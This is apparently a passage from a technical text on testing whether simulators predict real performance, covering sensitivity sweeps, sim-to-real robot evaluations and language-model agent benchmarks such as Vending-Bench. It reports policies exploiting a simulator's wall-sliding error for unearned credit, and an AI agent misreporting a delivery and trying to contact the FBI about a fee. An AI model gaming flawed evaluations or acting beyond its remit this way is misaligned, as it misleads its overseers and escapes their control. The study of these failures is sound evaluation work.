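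The lob gains three times as much as the aggressive groundstroke because a rally of lobs lasts about nine of the player's shots and a rally of groundstrokes about three, so an error in the lob's numbers has more chances to take effect. Slow, safe actions are therefore the easiest to overrate in a table like this one. Comparing the simulator with its calibration targets is unlikely to reveal the mistake. If lobs make up at most 15% of a professional's rally shots, an error of half a percentage point in the lob's losing rate changes the average losing rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

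How much this matters depends on the claim. A coach can't use the table to decide whether to teach lobs or neutral shots, but the wrong choice would lower the share of rallies won by only 1.7 percentage points with the published numbers and 0.9 with the changed ones. A claim that the agent wins most of its simulated matches would hold with either set of numbers.

### Sweeping the numbers

A sensitivity sweep repeats the analysis with other plausible values, to find out which numbers a conclusion depends on. The designer works through these steps:

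1. Set a low and a high value for each number in the parameter register, and write down the reason.
2. Change one number at a time, train a new agent at each value, and record both its score and its choice of actions.
3. Draw random combinations in which all the numbers vary together, and train an agent on each.
4. Report the values at which the conclusion changes.

Changing one number at a time is cheaper and easier to interpret, but it can miss combinations. Suppose each rally shot's chance of losing could be one percentage point higher or lower than the published value. The table below shows the share of rallies won with each shot:

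| Losing rates changed | Neutral | Lob | Net approach | Aggressive | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 54.5% | 51.9% | 51.6% | Neutral |
| Net approach 12% | 56.3% | 54.5% | 53.8% | 51.6% | Neutral |
| Aggressive 14% | 56.3% | 54.5% | 51.9% | 53.3% | Neutral |
| Neutral 8%, lob 6%, net approach 12% | 52.9% | 50.0% | 53.8% | 51.6% | Net approach |
| Neutral 8%, lob 6%, aggressive 14% | 52.9% | 50.0% | 51.9% | 53.3% | Aggressive |

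No single change within this range makes the net approach or the aggressive groundstroke the best shot, but combining these small changes can make any of the four shots the best.

Retraining makes a sweep slow. The tennis agent took about 70 minutes to train, so testing a low and a high value for each of the simulator's roughly 40 numbers would take 80 training runs, or almost four days on the same computer. Training results also vary by chance, so one run per value isn't enough to tell whether the new number caused a change in behaviour. Five runs at each value would take more than 19 days. Trying every combination of just three values per number is impossible, but 100 random combinations with one run each would take about five days.

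Solving a simplified version of the simulator is much faster. The calculations for the table above take a fraction of a second, so a designer could check thousands of combinations this way and retrain agents only where the best action changes.

A designer can also keep the trained policy fixed and change only the simulator. This shows how far the policy's score could fall if the simulator's numbers are wrong, but not whether an agent trained on other numbers would have learned something else. The tennis agent's mix of shots wins about 53% of rallies in the published table. If lobs lost 7% of the time instead of 5%, it would win 49.5%. By the same calculation, it would still win about 64% of points on serve and 51% on return, which is enough to win well over 90% of matches, so a sweep that recorded only matches won would miss the drop in rallies won.

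### How an apparent reversal disappeared

PixSim's tests with different numbers of fraud analysts show how easily a designer can read too much into such results. The queue-aware rule holds fewer transfers when analysts are busy. The rule with fixed cut-offs beat it with six analysts but not with three. Zeimarani and colleagues also tried four and five analysts to find out where the advantage disappeared. Each comparison used the same ten simulated worlds, one per random seed.

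The table shows how much more of the victims' money the fixed rule lost, in percentage points. Negative numbers favour the fixed rule, and the brackets contain 95% intervals:

| Analysts | First ten seeds | Ten other seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −8.9 [−9.5, −8.3] | |
| 5 | −4.4 [−5.6, −2.9] | −6.6 [−8.6, −4.7] |
| 4 | +4.6 [+3.1, +6.2] | +1.7 [−1.6, +5.1] |
| 3 | +2.1 [0.0, +4.3] | |

The queue-aware rule seemed clearly better with four analysts, but this was the strongest result in its favour among four team sizes, so the optimiser's curse applied. Zeimarani and colleagues therefore decided to accept the reversal only if the whole interval lay above zero, and then ran ten more seeds. It didn't, so they reported the reversal as unconfirmed.

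Combining all 20 seeds gives +3.1, with an interval entirely above zero. They published this figure but did not count it as confirmation, because the first ten seeds had suggested the idea. They also disclosed that the other ten were not completely fresh, because they already knew how the two rules had done on those seeds with teams of six and three when they chose to investigate four analysts.

The evidence for the broader finding is much stronger. Halving the team from six to three moved the comparison by 10.6 points towards the queue-aware rule, and the shift was in the same direction for all 20 seeds. A single run of PixSim with five policies takes about 46 minutes and 17.6 gigabytes of memory. The 20 runs behind the right-hand column would therefore take about 15 hours one after another, which is well worth the time if it avoids a false claim.

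Running the simulator with new seeds can't test its assumptions, however. If each case took 12 minutes instead of the assumed six, a team of six analysts would handle about as many cases as three do now, and the fixed rule's advantage would probably disappear. Zeimarani and colleagues plan to vary the time per case and the analysts' accuracy in later work. They also kept each rule's cut-offs the same for every team size, so the sweep doesn't compare the best version of each rule at each size.

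Another of their sweeps, which added noise to the program that scores transfers for signs of fraud, shows why a designer should record more than one measure. At the highest noise level, victims lost 55% of their money under the fixed rule, which looked better than the 78% they lost with no intervention. But the rule also blocked about 423,000 legitimate transfers. Including the assumed cost of those mistakes, the total damage was 7.8 times the amount the victims had at stake.

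### Training on many versions at once

A designer who finds that a conclusion is fragile can train the agent to cope with the uncertainty. In domain randomisation, the simulator draws new values for its uncertain numbers at the start of each match, and the agent learns one policy for all of them. Antonova and colleagues did this on a small scale by varying the friction in their tool-turning simulator.

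Suppose the simulator draws the lob's losing rate uniformly between 4% and 6% for each match, and the agent can't observe the value. The lob is the best shot in a third of these matches, but on average it wins 54.7% of rallies, compared with 56.3% for the neutral shot. An agent that maximises its chance of winning rallies would therefore learn to play neutral shots. If trained on a fixed rate of 4.5%, it would learn to lob.

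An agent with a memory might do better by working out which version of the simulator it is playing in and adjusting. This can work when the agent can estimate the unknown number quickly. For example, a robot may be able to tell from one swing that a tool is slippery. But a tennis player would need thousands of lobs to tell a losing rate of 4.5% from one of 5%, so remembering one match would help little.

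Randomised training needs only one policy instead of one for each setting, although learning usually takes longer because the task varies more. The agent can still rely on errors outside the randomised ranges if those ranges are too narrow, and may learn a cautious policy that does nothing particularly well if they are too wide. Randomised training can't replace a sweep because the final policy doesn't show which number mattered.

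Robust optimisation, also called worst-case optimisation, is stricter. It takes a set of possible simulators and chooses the policy whose lowest score across the set is highest. If every rally shot could lose one percentage point more or less often than the table says, the worst results are:

| Repeated shot | Highest losing rate | Rallies won at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral rally shot | 8% | 52.9% |
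| Defensive lob | 6% | 50.0% |
| Approach to the net | 14% | 50.0% |
| Aggressive groundstroke | 16% | 50.0% |

The neutral shot is the safest choice, although any of the other three could be better. It also limits regret, which is the shortfall from the best available shot. Within these ranges, the regret from always hitting neutral shots is at most 7 percentage points of rallies, compared with 10 for each of the other shots. So there can be a good reason to choose one action even when a sweep leaves the best action uncertain.

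The computing time depends on how the designer describes the uncertainty. If each number in a small table has its own range, an exact solver can use the least favourable values with little extra time. If the designer uses a set of ten different simulators, every candidate policy has to be tested in all ten. If the simulator is too large to solve, the designer can train a second program to choose the worst numbers while the agent learns, but training both together is slower and less stable.

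Planning for the worst case can make a policy too cautious, because a single implausible setting may determine the result. The result also depends on the ranges the designer chooses. If the designer allowed the neutral shot to lose up to 9% of the time and kept the other ranges the same, all four shots would have the same worst result of 50%.

### Grading with a second model

Another precaution is to choose the policy with one model and evaluate it with another. In *Monte Carlo Pass Search for Setpieces*, Kang (2026) tested this on 170 corners and 79 free kicks from 30 matches in Serie A, Italy's top football league, searching for a better way to kick each ball into the penalty area.

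Kang's simulator calculates the flight of the ball and uses models learned from data to predict how all 22 players move and who touches the ball first. A value model then estimates expected goals, the number of goals the situation is worth on average. For each set piece, the program tries about 180 deliveries with eight simulated futures each, then tests the most promising ones with 48 more.

A search on this scale is likely to pick some deliveries because of lucky futures, so Kang values the final choice on fresh ones. That can't correct a value model that consistently overrates a certain kind of delivery. Kang therefore had other value models judge the chosen deliveries as well. The gains below are in expected goals per set piece, compared with the delivery the team actually used:

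| Value model used in the search | Gain according to the same model | Gain according to separate models |
|---|---|---|
| One neural network | 0.0143 | 0.0027 to 0.0041 |
| Average of five networks | 0.0086 | 0.0084 |
| Average of five networks, trained on half of the matches | 0.0100 | 0.0082 |

The second row uses another five-network average as the judge. The third row averages the results of two searches, each judged by the model trained on the other half of the matches.

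A single network overestimated its own gain by a factor of three to five. Every number in the table comes from matches the models had not seen in training, so ordinary tests on unseen data didn't protect against this problem. Averaging five networks removed most of it, because a weak delivery then scores highly only if several networks overestimate it at once. Some of the overestimation returned with half the training data.

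Kang's main estimate, from a separate judge, is a gain of 0.0085 expected goals per set piece. This is a 28% improvement over the actual deliveries and adds up to about 1.4 goals per team in a season. Kang also repeated the search using only deliveries that resemble real ones, which kept the search close to situations covered by the models' data, and the gain was almost as large, at 0.0079. A tennis designer could run a similar test by limiting lobs to 15% of rally shots and measuring how much the agent's score falls.

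The advice for individual set pieces was less reliable than the average gain. When Kang trained all the models five times independently, the best target for the same set piece typically moved by 2.7 metres. Kang recommends treating the targets as zones instead of exact points.

A second model is a useful check only if it doesn't share the first model's errors. In Kang's study, every evaluation model valued play from the same kind of simulated defence, which left 33–37% of attackers near the ball's landing zone unmarked, compared with 24.5% in real matches. Attackers therefore won the ball slightly too easily, whichever evaluation model was used. The study didn't test the recommended deliveries in real matches, so it has shown the gain only in simulation.

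For a hand-calibrated simulator, the closest equivalent is a second table of probabilities, set by another person from different sources without seeing the first table or the trained agent. The agent can then be tested in the second simulator without retraining. The tennis agent averaged under three seconds per match even while learning, so a test of 500 matches should take less than half an hour. Most of the time would go into designing the second table.

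### Uncertain ranges and untested structure

A critic could object that these tests still depend on the designer's guesses. The designer who guessed 5% for the lob also guesses that the true value lies between 4% and 6%, and can make a result look robust by choosing narrow ranges. A sweep also varies only the parameters already in the simulator. The tennis simulator has no parameter for an opponent's memory, so the sweep can't test its effect.

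A designer can partly answer the first part of the objection by publishing the point at which the conclusion changes, such as a losing rate of 4.67% for the lob, instead of only reporting that the result held within a chosen range. Readers can then judge for themselves whether the true value might be lower. It also helps to fix the ranges before seeing results and to have several people set them independently. Where there is data, approximate Bayesian computation can supply combinations of values that match the calibration targets, so the sweep doesn't waste time on those the evidence already rules out.

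Testing the structure means writing another version of the simulator with a different mechanism. Kang tried several such versions. Replacing the learned goalkeeper with a fixed rule made no clear difference to the gain, but letting defenders react to where the attackers were heading reduced it by 0.0016, or about a fifth. These checks are informative because each changes one behaviour that could have produced the result.

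In PixSim, the universal use of one rule is a structural assumption of this kind. Every bank in the simulator applies the same rule to all transfers, including those that criminals use to move stolen money onwards. A rule can therefore save money in two places. Zeimarani and colleagues report the two amounts separately, as shares of the victims' money:

| Team and rule | Stopped at the victim's transfer | Held by stopping a later transfer |
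|---|---|---|
| Six analysts, fixed rule | 57% | 23% |
| Six analysts, queue-aware rule | 52% | 16% |
| Three analysts, fixed rule | 24% | 27% |
| Three analysts, queue-aware rule | 40% | 16% |

A bank that adopted a rule alone could not count on other banks to stop the later transfers. With three analysts, the queue-aware rule does clearly better on the victims' own transfers, though the two rules are about equal in total losses. With six analysts, the fixed rule does better on both measures. Varying the simulator's numbers would not have revealed this difference, because every bank would still have followed the same rule. Zeimarani and colleagues plan to simulate partial adoption.

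A designer can't write every possible variant of the simulator, so the first ones should test the conclusions being claimed. For each conclusion, the designer can ask an expert in the real system for the most likely reason it would fail there, and build that reason into the simulator. For the tennis agent's flat wide serve, that means adding a returner who remembers earlier serves, which is far less work than varying all 40 of the simulator's numbers.

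## Comparing simulated scores with the real system

A sensitivity sweep compares versions of a simulator that make different assumptions, so it can't reveal an error that all the versions share. Finding such an error requires running policies in the real system. Researchers call the difference between a policy's simulated and real performance the sim-to-real gap. A simulator's predictive validity is how well its scores predict the policies' real scores, or at least their ranking.

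### Running the same policies in both worlds

In a paired evaluation, researchers run the same policies in the simulator and in the real system, with the same starting situations and the same definition of success. One policy is enough to measure the gap between simulated and real scores, but researchers need several to check whether the simulator ranks policies correctly. If they plan to use the simulator to evaluate policies trained in it, they should include some of that kind in the comparison. Training exploits a simulator's errors, so a simulator may rank hand-written policies well and learned ones badly.

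Researchers use three main measures of agreement. The Pearson correlation shows how closely the pairs of scores follow a rising straight line. If x is a policy's simulated score and y its real score, it is:

r = Σ(x − mean x)(y − mean y) / √[Σ(x − mean x)² × Σ(y − mean y)²]

Pearson's correlation is 1 for a perfect rising line, 0 if there is no linear relationship and −1 for a perfect falling line. Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks instead of their scores, so it depends only on their order.

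Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) introduced the third measure, mean maximum rank violation, in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. For each policy, they find the others that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it and take the largest difference in real score. They then average these differences over all policies. The result is 0 if the simulator's ranking is correct, and it stays small if the simulator misorders only policies with similar real scores.

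Consider four robot policies and two simulators:

| Policy | Real success | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| C | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| D | 80% | 80% | 90% |

| Measure | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Rank correlation | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Real success lost by choosing the simulator's favourite | 10 points | 0 |

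Simulator 1 has the higher Pearson correlation and the smaller rank violation, but it ranks the wrong policy first. Simulator 2 swaps the two worst policies, which doesn't matter to someone who wants the best one. A designer who plans to use the simulator to choose a policy should therefore also report the last row.

A constant error doesn't affect any of the three measures. Both simulators score the four policies 10 points too high on average, and subtracting 10 from every simulated score would leave every figure in the second table unchanged. A high correlation can support the claim that policy X beats policy Y, but a claim that real performance will be about N also requires knowing the size of the errors.

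Li, Hsu and colleagues also point out that the Pearson correlation depends on how different the policies are. When all of them perform about equally well in reality, small random differences can change it drastically. Real scores are often this noisy because trials are expensive, so few are run. With 20 real trials per policy, the difference between C and D would have a standard error of almost 14 percentage points, so the real test could easily rank them wrongly too. Reducing the standard error to five points would take about 150 trials per policy.

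### Robots that slid along walls

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020), an early paired evaluation of the simulator behind the 2019 Habitat Challenge, tested whether the contest's results would hold on a real robot. In the contest, simulated robots had to find their way to a given point in an unfamiliar building.

The team trained nine navigation policies in simulation, varying the cameras and the simulator settings used for training. They then set up three arrangements of cardboard obstacles in a laboratory, scanned each one with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into Habitat. Every policy attempted five routes in each arrangement, three times in the laboratory and three times in simulation, for a total of 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones. The real runs took about 40 hours, while a simulated test takes less than a minute.

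The team measured success rate, the share of runs that ended within 20 centimetres of the goal, and success weighted by path length, which gives full credit for reaching the goal by the shortest route, less for a detour and none for a failure. Under the contest's settings, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.60 for the weighted score and only 0.18 for success rate. All but one of the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, so their success rates were too similar to distinguish them well, as with the tennis agent's match wins.

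Part of the problem was that when a simulated robot drove into a wall, it slid along the wall instead of stopping. Habitat measured the distance travelled as a straight line from the robot's old position to its new one, even if that line passed through the wall. A policy could therefore earn credit for a path shorter than the shortest real one. The real robot had bump sensors that stopped it on contact.

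The published scores show how much this distorted the comparison. These are averages of the weighted score:

| Policies | Real robot | Simulator with sliding | Simulator without sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three trained with sliding | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Six trained without sliding | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

With sliding enabled, the simulator overestimated the first group's scores by 0.16 and the second's by 0.08. With sliding disabled, it underestimated both by about 0.05, which barely affects the comparison between them. Kadian and colleagues write that policies which exploit sliding fail disastrously in the real world. In this room, however, the policies trained with sliding did slightly better on average than the others. The groups also differed in how much random movement error they had trained with.

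Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 settings of the simulator, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best agreement came without sliding and without any movement error:

| | Contest settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for plain success | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Correlation for the weighted score | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

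Simulated and real scores agreed best when the simulator left out movement errors, even though these errors came from measurements of this type of robot and should have made the simulator more realistic. Kadian and colleagues suggest that the error model may not have matched the conditions in their laboratory.

The improvement probably looks larger than it is, because the team chose the settings and measured the correlation with the same nine policies. With so few policies, the correlations are also imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.41 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.84, and −0.55 to 0.75 for 0.18, without allowing for the choice among 22 settings. A fairer test would choose the settings with eight policies, predict the real score of the ninth, and repeat this for each policy. Turning off sliding is easier to defend than removing the movement errors, because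 the robot's bump sensors justify it independently of the scores.

Despite the low correlation, the policy with the best weighted score on the real robot also came first under the contest's settings, though only by 0.81 to 0.80.

### Robot arms in 2026

Most recent comparisons use robot arms that pick up and arrange objects. Neural networks control the arms, usually by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. Several teams report strong agreement between simulation and reality:

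- Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, build a simulated scene from a single video of the real one. Over seven tasks, the average Pearson correlation was 0.91 and the mean maximum rank violation 0.018.
- *MANIGUARD* (2026) compares three policies in four settings, with 30 runs of each combination in each world. The correlation for task success was also 0.91.
- Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, trained a video model on recordings of a real robot and used it as the simulator. They report strong correlations on four tasks without giving a coefficient in the main text.

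Two other studies are less encouraging. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five policies in three simulators and on a real robot, while changing the lighting, layout, instructions or objects. The average rank correlations for the three simulators were 0.70, 0.58 and 0.40. *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* (2026) covers nine policies and reports rank correlations of only 0.18 to 0.58, depending on the score.

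Part of the difference between these figures comes from the choice of measure. The correlation of 0.18 is for the furthest point that a policy reached in a task. The Pearson correlation for the same published scores is 0.75. One policy, π0.5, scored far above the others both in simulation and on the real system, which is enough to produce a positive correlation. Without it, the Pearson correlation falls to about 0.32. So the simulator identified the best policy but was little help in ranking most of the others.

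### Why some comparisons agree better than others

The nine-policy comparison uses data from *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones. Only six tasks appear in both sets. The rank correlations use each policy's overall scores, so a policy's rank could differ between simulation and the real world because the tasks differ, even if the simulator were perfect. In the *SimFoundry* comparison, by contrast, each simulated scene copies a real one.

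The comparison also depends on how widely the policies differ in performance. In the *RoboDojo* data, eight of the nine policies succeeded in fewer than 5% of real attempts. The percentages are consistent with about 170 attempts per policy, so the second-place policy would have succeeded eight times and the sixth-place policy three times. No simulator could reliably predict a ranking that depends on so few successes. Ranawaka and colleagues avoided this problem by giving easier tasks to untuned policies and harder ones to policies trained on real demonstrations. Wang and colleagues included policies saved partway through training, which also widens the spread if the unfinished ones are clearly worse. A correlation from such a mixed group may not apply when a designer needs to choose between two good policies.

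The *SimFoundry* comparison uses only five policies on four of the tasks and three on the other three. If simulated and real scores were unrelated, a task with three policies would still show a Pearson correlation above 0.9 about 14% of the time, and a task with five would do so about 2% of the time. An average of 0.91 over seven tasks is very unlikely to be luck, but the correlation for a single task with three policies is weak evidence.

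The gap between simulated and real scores also depends on the type of task. *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* reports separate results for the six tasks that exist both in simulation and on real robots. On average, filling a pen holder went better on the real robots than in simulation, and stacking bowls or sweeping blocks was only mildly worse for some policies. Hanging mugs, inserting tubes and sorting objects were much worse for most policies. A bowl can land a centimetre off centre and still stack, but small errors in friction or position determine whether a tube goes into its hole.

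A simulator that predicts one score may fail to predict another. In the *MANIGUARD* comparison, the correlation between simulation and the real system was 0.91 for task success but 0.09 for the rate of safety violations. The simulator reproduced the kind of accident, such as a policy knocking an object over before opening a drawer, but not how often it happened. A designer making a claim about safety therefore needs a paired evaluation of safety, even if the simulator predicts task success well.

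### Simulators tuned to the policies they judge

Li, Hsu and colleagues tuned their simulator, SIMPLER, without using any policy's score. SIMPLER copies two common robot set-ups. They replayed the commands from recorded real movements in the simulator and adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until it followed the recorded path. They also placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects. Over roughly 1,500 runs in simulation and on real robots, the simulated and real scores correlated strongly. Because they tuned the arm to recorded movements rather than to scores, this correlation is better evidence than one the designers had maximised directly.

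SIMPLER's agreement with real robots didn't extend to all later policies. *AutoEval* (2025) reports that SIMPLER matched reality well on some tasks, such as opening a drawer, but that one policy did very poorly in simulation at putting a toy eggplant in a sink and often succeeded on the real robot. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* reports an average rank correlation of 0.40 for SIMPLER. How well a simulator predicts real performance therefore depends on the policies and tasks being tested, and a designer has to check it again for each new kind of policy.

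Another approach is to adapt the policies to the simulator. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* describes giving each policy a little extra training on simulated demonstrations, so that the simulator's appearance alone doesn't impair its performance. Ten demonstrations per task raised the average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. With 20, the simulator was worse at showing which changes to a scene harm a policy most than it was with no extra training. This is a reasonable way to remove an irrelevant difference, but, as in the Habitat study, the amount of training was chosen by how well simulated and real scores agreed for the same five policies.

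A higher average correlation also doesn't guarantee better choices. Before the extra training, the best and second-best of the three simulators each ranked the real winner first under three of the four types of change. A designer who always chose π0.5 would have done just as well. The real scores were also uncertain, because there were only five real runs for each combination of policy, task and type of change.

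Errors in judging success can weaken the agreement further. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) report that the best of 13 automatic judges of robot videos had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77. If such a judge is equally accurate on both, it will score true success rates of 80% and 40% as about 66% and 45%. This shrinks the difference from 40 points to about 22, which random variation can hide more easily.

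### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

A paired evaluation can also improve an estimate of one policy's real performance. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present a method called SureSim. They draw many starting situations at random, recreate all of them in the simulator and run a small random selection on the real robot as well. The simplest version of the estimate is:

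real success ≈ average simulated score in the extra runs + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired runs

The second term corrects the simulator's bias. Suppose a policy succeeds in 60% of 1,000 extra simulated runs. In 40 paired runs, it succeeds 26 times in simulation (65%) and 20 times in reality (50%). The correction is −15 points, so the estimate is 45%. The estimate is lower than the 50% in the real runs because the 40 situations appear to have been easier than usual, with a simulated success rate of 65% rather than 60%.

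On average, the estimate is right even if the simulator is badly biased, as long as the paired situations are a random sample of the ones that matter. The simulator's quality affects the precision. What counts here is whether the same policy tends to succeed in the same situations in both worlds, which is different from whether the simulator ranks policies correctly. If success rates are the same in both worlds and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes across situations, the error variance with unlimited simulated runs is:

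2 × (1 − ρ) × the variance from the real runs alone

For 40 real runs and a success rate of 50%, this gives:

| Correlation across situations | Standard error | Number of real runs with the same precision and no simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.5 points | 200 |
| 0.6 | 7.1 points | 50 |
| 0.5 | 7.9 points | 40 |
| 0 | 11.2 points | 20 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the simulator adds nothing, and below that it makes the estimate worse. The correction term contains the random variation of both the simulated and real scores, which cancels only if the two are positively correlated. Giving the simulated scores less weight can limit this damage. With the best possible weight, the error variance is (1 − ρ²) times the variance from real runs alone, so a correlation of 0.3 would reduce the number of real runs needed by 9%, and a correlation of 0 would not reduce it at all. However, the analyst has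 to estimate that weight from the few paired runs.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on two robot-arm policies and found that it saved 20–25% of the real trials. By the simple formula, that saving implies a correlation of about 0.6, although their confidence intervals use a more cautious calculation. They also discuss a case in which the gap was too large for the simulator to help, and offer a hedged version of the method for such cases, which reserves a quarter of the permitted error rate for an interval based on real trials alone.

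The method would help little with the tennis simulator, whose matches differ at the start only in who serves and in the opponent's skill number. Simulated scores would therefore give almost no information about which real matches the policy would lose, and their correlation with real scores across situations would be close to zero. The simulator would have to represent differences between opponents before simulated matches could replace real ones.

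### From simulated to emulated networks

Few organisations would let an experimental agent defend a working computer network, so researchers use emulation as an intermediate step. An emulator runs real operating systems and software on virtual machines, so commands can fail or take longer than expected, and an attack succeeds only if it works against that software.

In 2021, Maxwell Standen and colleagues described CybORG, which has a simulator and an emulator with a common interface, so that an agent can train in one and run in the other. They reported only initial tests, which they took as a sign that the approach was feasible. Such tests show that the connection works, but finding out whether simulated scores predict emulated ones would require running several defenders against several attackers in both.

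In 2023, Li Li and colleagues reported a more direct transfer with CyGIL, which automatically generates a simulator from an emulated network. Agents trained in minutes in the simulator, rather than days in the emulator, and then made decisions equally well in the emulated network. The team called these results preliminary. The simulator was generated from the same network used for the test, so the results don't show that an agent could defend a different network.

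Emulation can at least expose unrealistic rules in a hand-calibrated simulator. For example, Tholl and colleagues' patch score protects a machine against every kind of attack at once. On an emulated machine, a patch closes particular security holes and leaves others open, so a designer could test which attacks still work. The emulator can't show how quickly human attackers find another way in. Unless someone adds it, the emulator also lacks the ordinary employee activity that makes real attacks hard to notice.

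### When no real trial is possible

Some policies are too dangerous, slow or expensive to try on the real system. Automation can sometimes help. *AutoEval* used automated robot stations to cut the human time for real evaluations by more than 99%. Where automation isn't an option, a designer can still look for evidence that the simulator is wrong.

A designer can test a simulator by tuning it to records from all but one period, then predicting the held-out period. This test is most informative when the held-out period includes a change in how people acted or in the rules they followed, as in PixSim's failed prediction for 2026. A wrong prediction shows that the simulator can't handle that kind of change. A correct prediction is weaker evidence about how a learned policy would perform, because nobody in the records behaved as the policy does.

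For tennis, the designer could hold out players with unusual habits instead of a season. The simulator would play each player's recorded mix of shots, and the designer would compare the predicted share of points won with the actual share. If the table overrated players who rarely attack, it would probably also overrate an agent that lobs.

How well a policy predicts recorded actions is not a reliable guide to how well it will do on the real robot. *AutoEval* reports that policies with lower prediction error on unseen recordings tended to do worse on the real robot. A policy can imitate most of a movement closely and still miss the moment when the gripper has to close.

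**Expert comparison.** Experts can examine simulated and real records side by side without knowing which is which. If an expert picks out the simulated record in 15 of 20 pairs, they are unlikely to be guessing, since guessing would do that well only about 2% of the time. The expert can then say which details looked wrong. For example, a tennis coach would probably notice at once that a simulated player lobs on 60% of rally shots. The comparison can show that the simulator doesn't resemble the real system in the respects the expert examined. Even if the expert can't tell the records apart, the simulator may still respond wrongly to actions that appear in neither set.

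Experts can also rank a few policies before they see the simulated scores. Where their ranking differs from the simulator's, the designer can examine those policies and ask each expert what would have to happen in the real system for the simulator's ranking to be right. The simulator isn't necessarily wrong in these cases, because a good new strategy may surprise experts.

A designer can often test one part of a simulator when testing the whole policy is impossible. Replaying recorded commands, as Li, Hsu and colleagues did, tests the simulated arm without running a policy. In tennis, a practice session could test the assumption that returners have no memory. The server would hit 90% of serves wide to one returner and 60% wide to another of similar ability, then swap the patterns on a later day. In the earlier serving example, a server who goes wide 90% of the time does almost ten percentage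 points worse against a returner who notices the pattern. With about 200 serves per pattern, the estimated difference between the patterns would have a standard error of five percentage points.

A partial experiment can refute a single number or assumption, which is enough to reject the agent's strategy if the strategy depends on it. A series of successful partial experiments can't establish that the whole simulator is right, because each part may work on its own while the simulator leaves out how the parts affect one another. For example, it may omit that an opponent who tires stops chasing wide serves and begins to guess.

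## Simulated customers and users in tests of language-model agents

Developers often test language-model agents in simulators because trials with real people are slow and expensive. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading the latest results and using a tool, for example to send an email or change a price. The simulator usually has to imitate people, such as customers deciding whether to buy or callers asking for a refund. Some designers write formulas for how these people behave, while others have a second language model play them.

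### How Vending-Bench simulates customers

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, tested whether language models can run a vending machine for months. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds suppliers with a search engine, orders by email, has a helper program fill the machine, and sets prices. Once a day, the simulator works out how much of each product customers buy:

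1. The language model GPT-4o has written three numbers for the product. These are a reference price, the base sales at that price, and a price elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales for each 1% change in price.
2. The simulator compares the agent's price with the reference price and uses the elasticity to calculate a factor, which multiplies the base sales.
3. Further factors for the day of the week, the month and the weather multiply the result.
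4. A variety factor rewards a good range of products and penalises an excessive one, cutting sales by at most half.
5. The simulator adds random noise, rounds to a whole number and limits sales to the stock in the machine.

No sales records enter this process, so GPT-4o's three numbers are assumptions. Their effect on the best price is easy to calculate. Suppose a drink costs the agent $1, the reference price is $2 and base sales are 10 a day. If sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, the daily profits are:

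| Elasticity | Best price | Profit at the best price | Profit at the $2 reference price |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | $2.50 | $11.25 | $10.00 |
| −2 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| −3 | $1.83 | $10.42 | $10.00 |

An agent that always charged the customary price would earn at least 89% of the possible profit in all three cases. The factors for day, month and weather cancel, as they did in LemonadeBench, so they affect only how much the agent should stock. In the best run, the agent noticed that it sold more at weekends and took this into account.

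### What the Vending-Bench scores measure

Prices therefore explain little of the difference between agents. The number of units sold varied far more. These are some of the results, with five runs per model and one human participant:

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human | $844 | $844 | 344 |
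| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

Most agents stopped making sales long before the end of a run. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated an order as delivered when it hadn't arrived, failed to fill the machine, announced that it was closing the business and tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such failures and when the model's working memory became full.

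The simulator can test the skills behind these failures, such as ordering in time, keeping track of deliveries and continuing a routine for months. The failures depend on the delay between ordering and delivery, so changing an elasticity would not remove them. The simulator can't show whether an agent would understand real customers, because the simulated customers in this version never speak. GPT-4o gained no visible advantage from working in a market whose prices it had written.

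The dollar amounts are harder to interpret. Runs ended after 2,000 messages instead of a fixed number of days, so o3-mini's longest run covered 222 days while the human's covered 67. Net worth includes unsold stock at its purchase price, and only one of the ten runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini finished with more cash than the initial $500. The paper also has no scripted baseline. An agent that only waited would have $400 after 50 days, more than GPT-4o's average.

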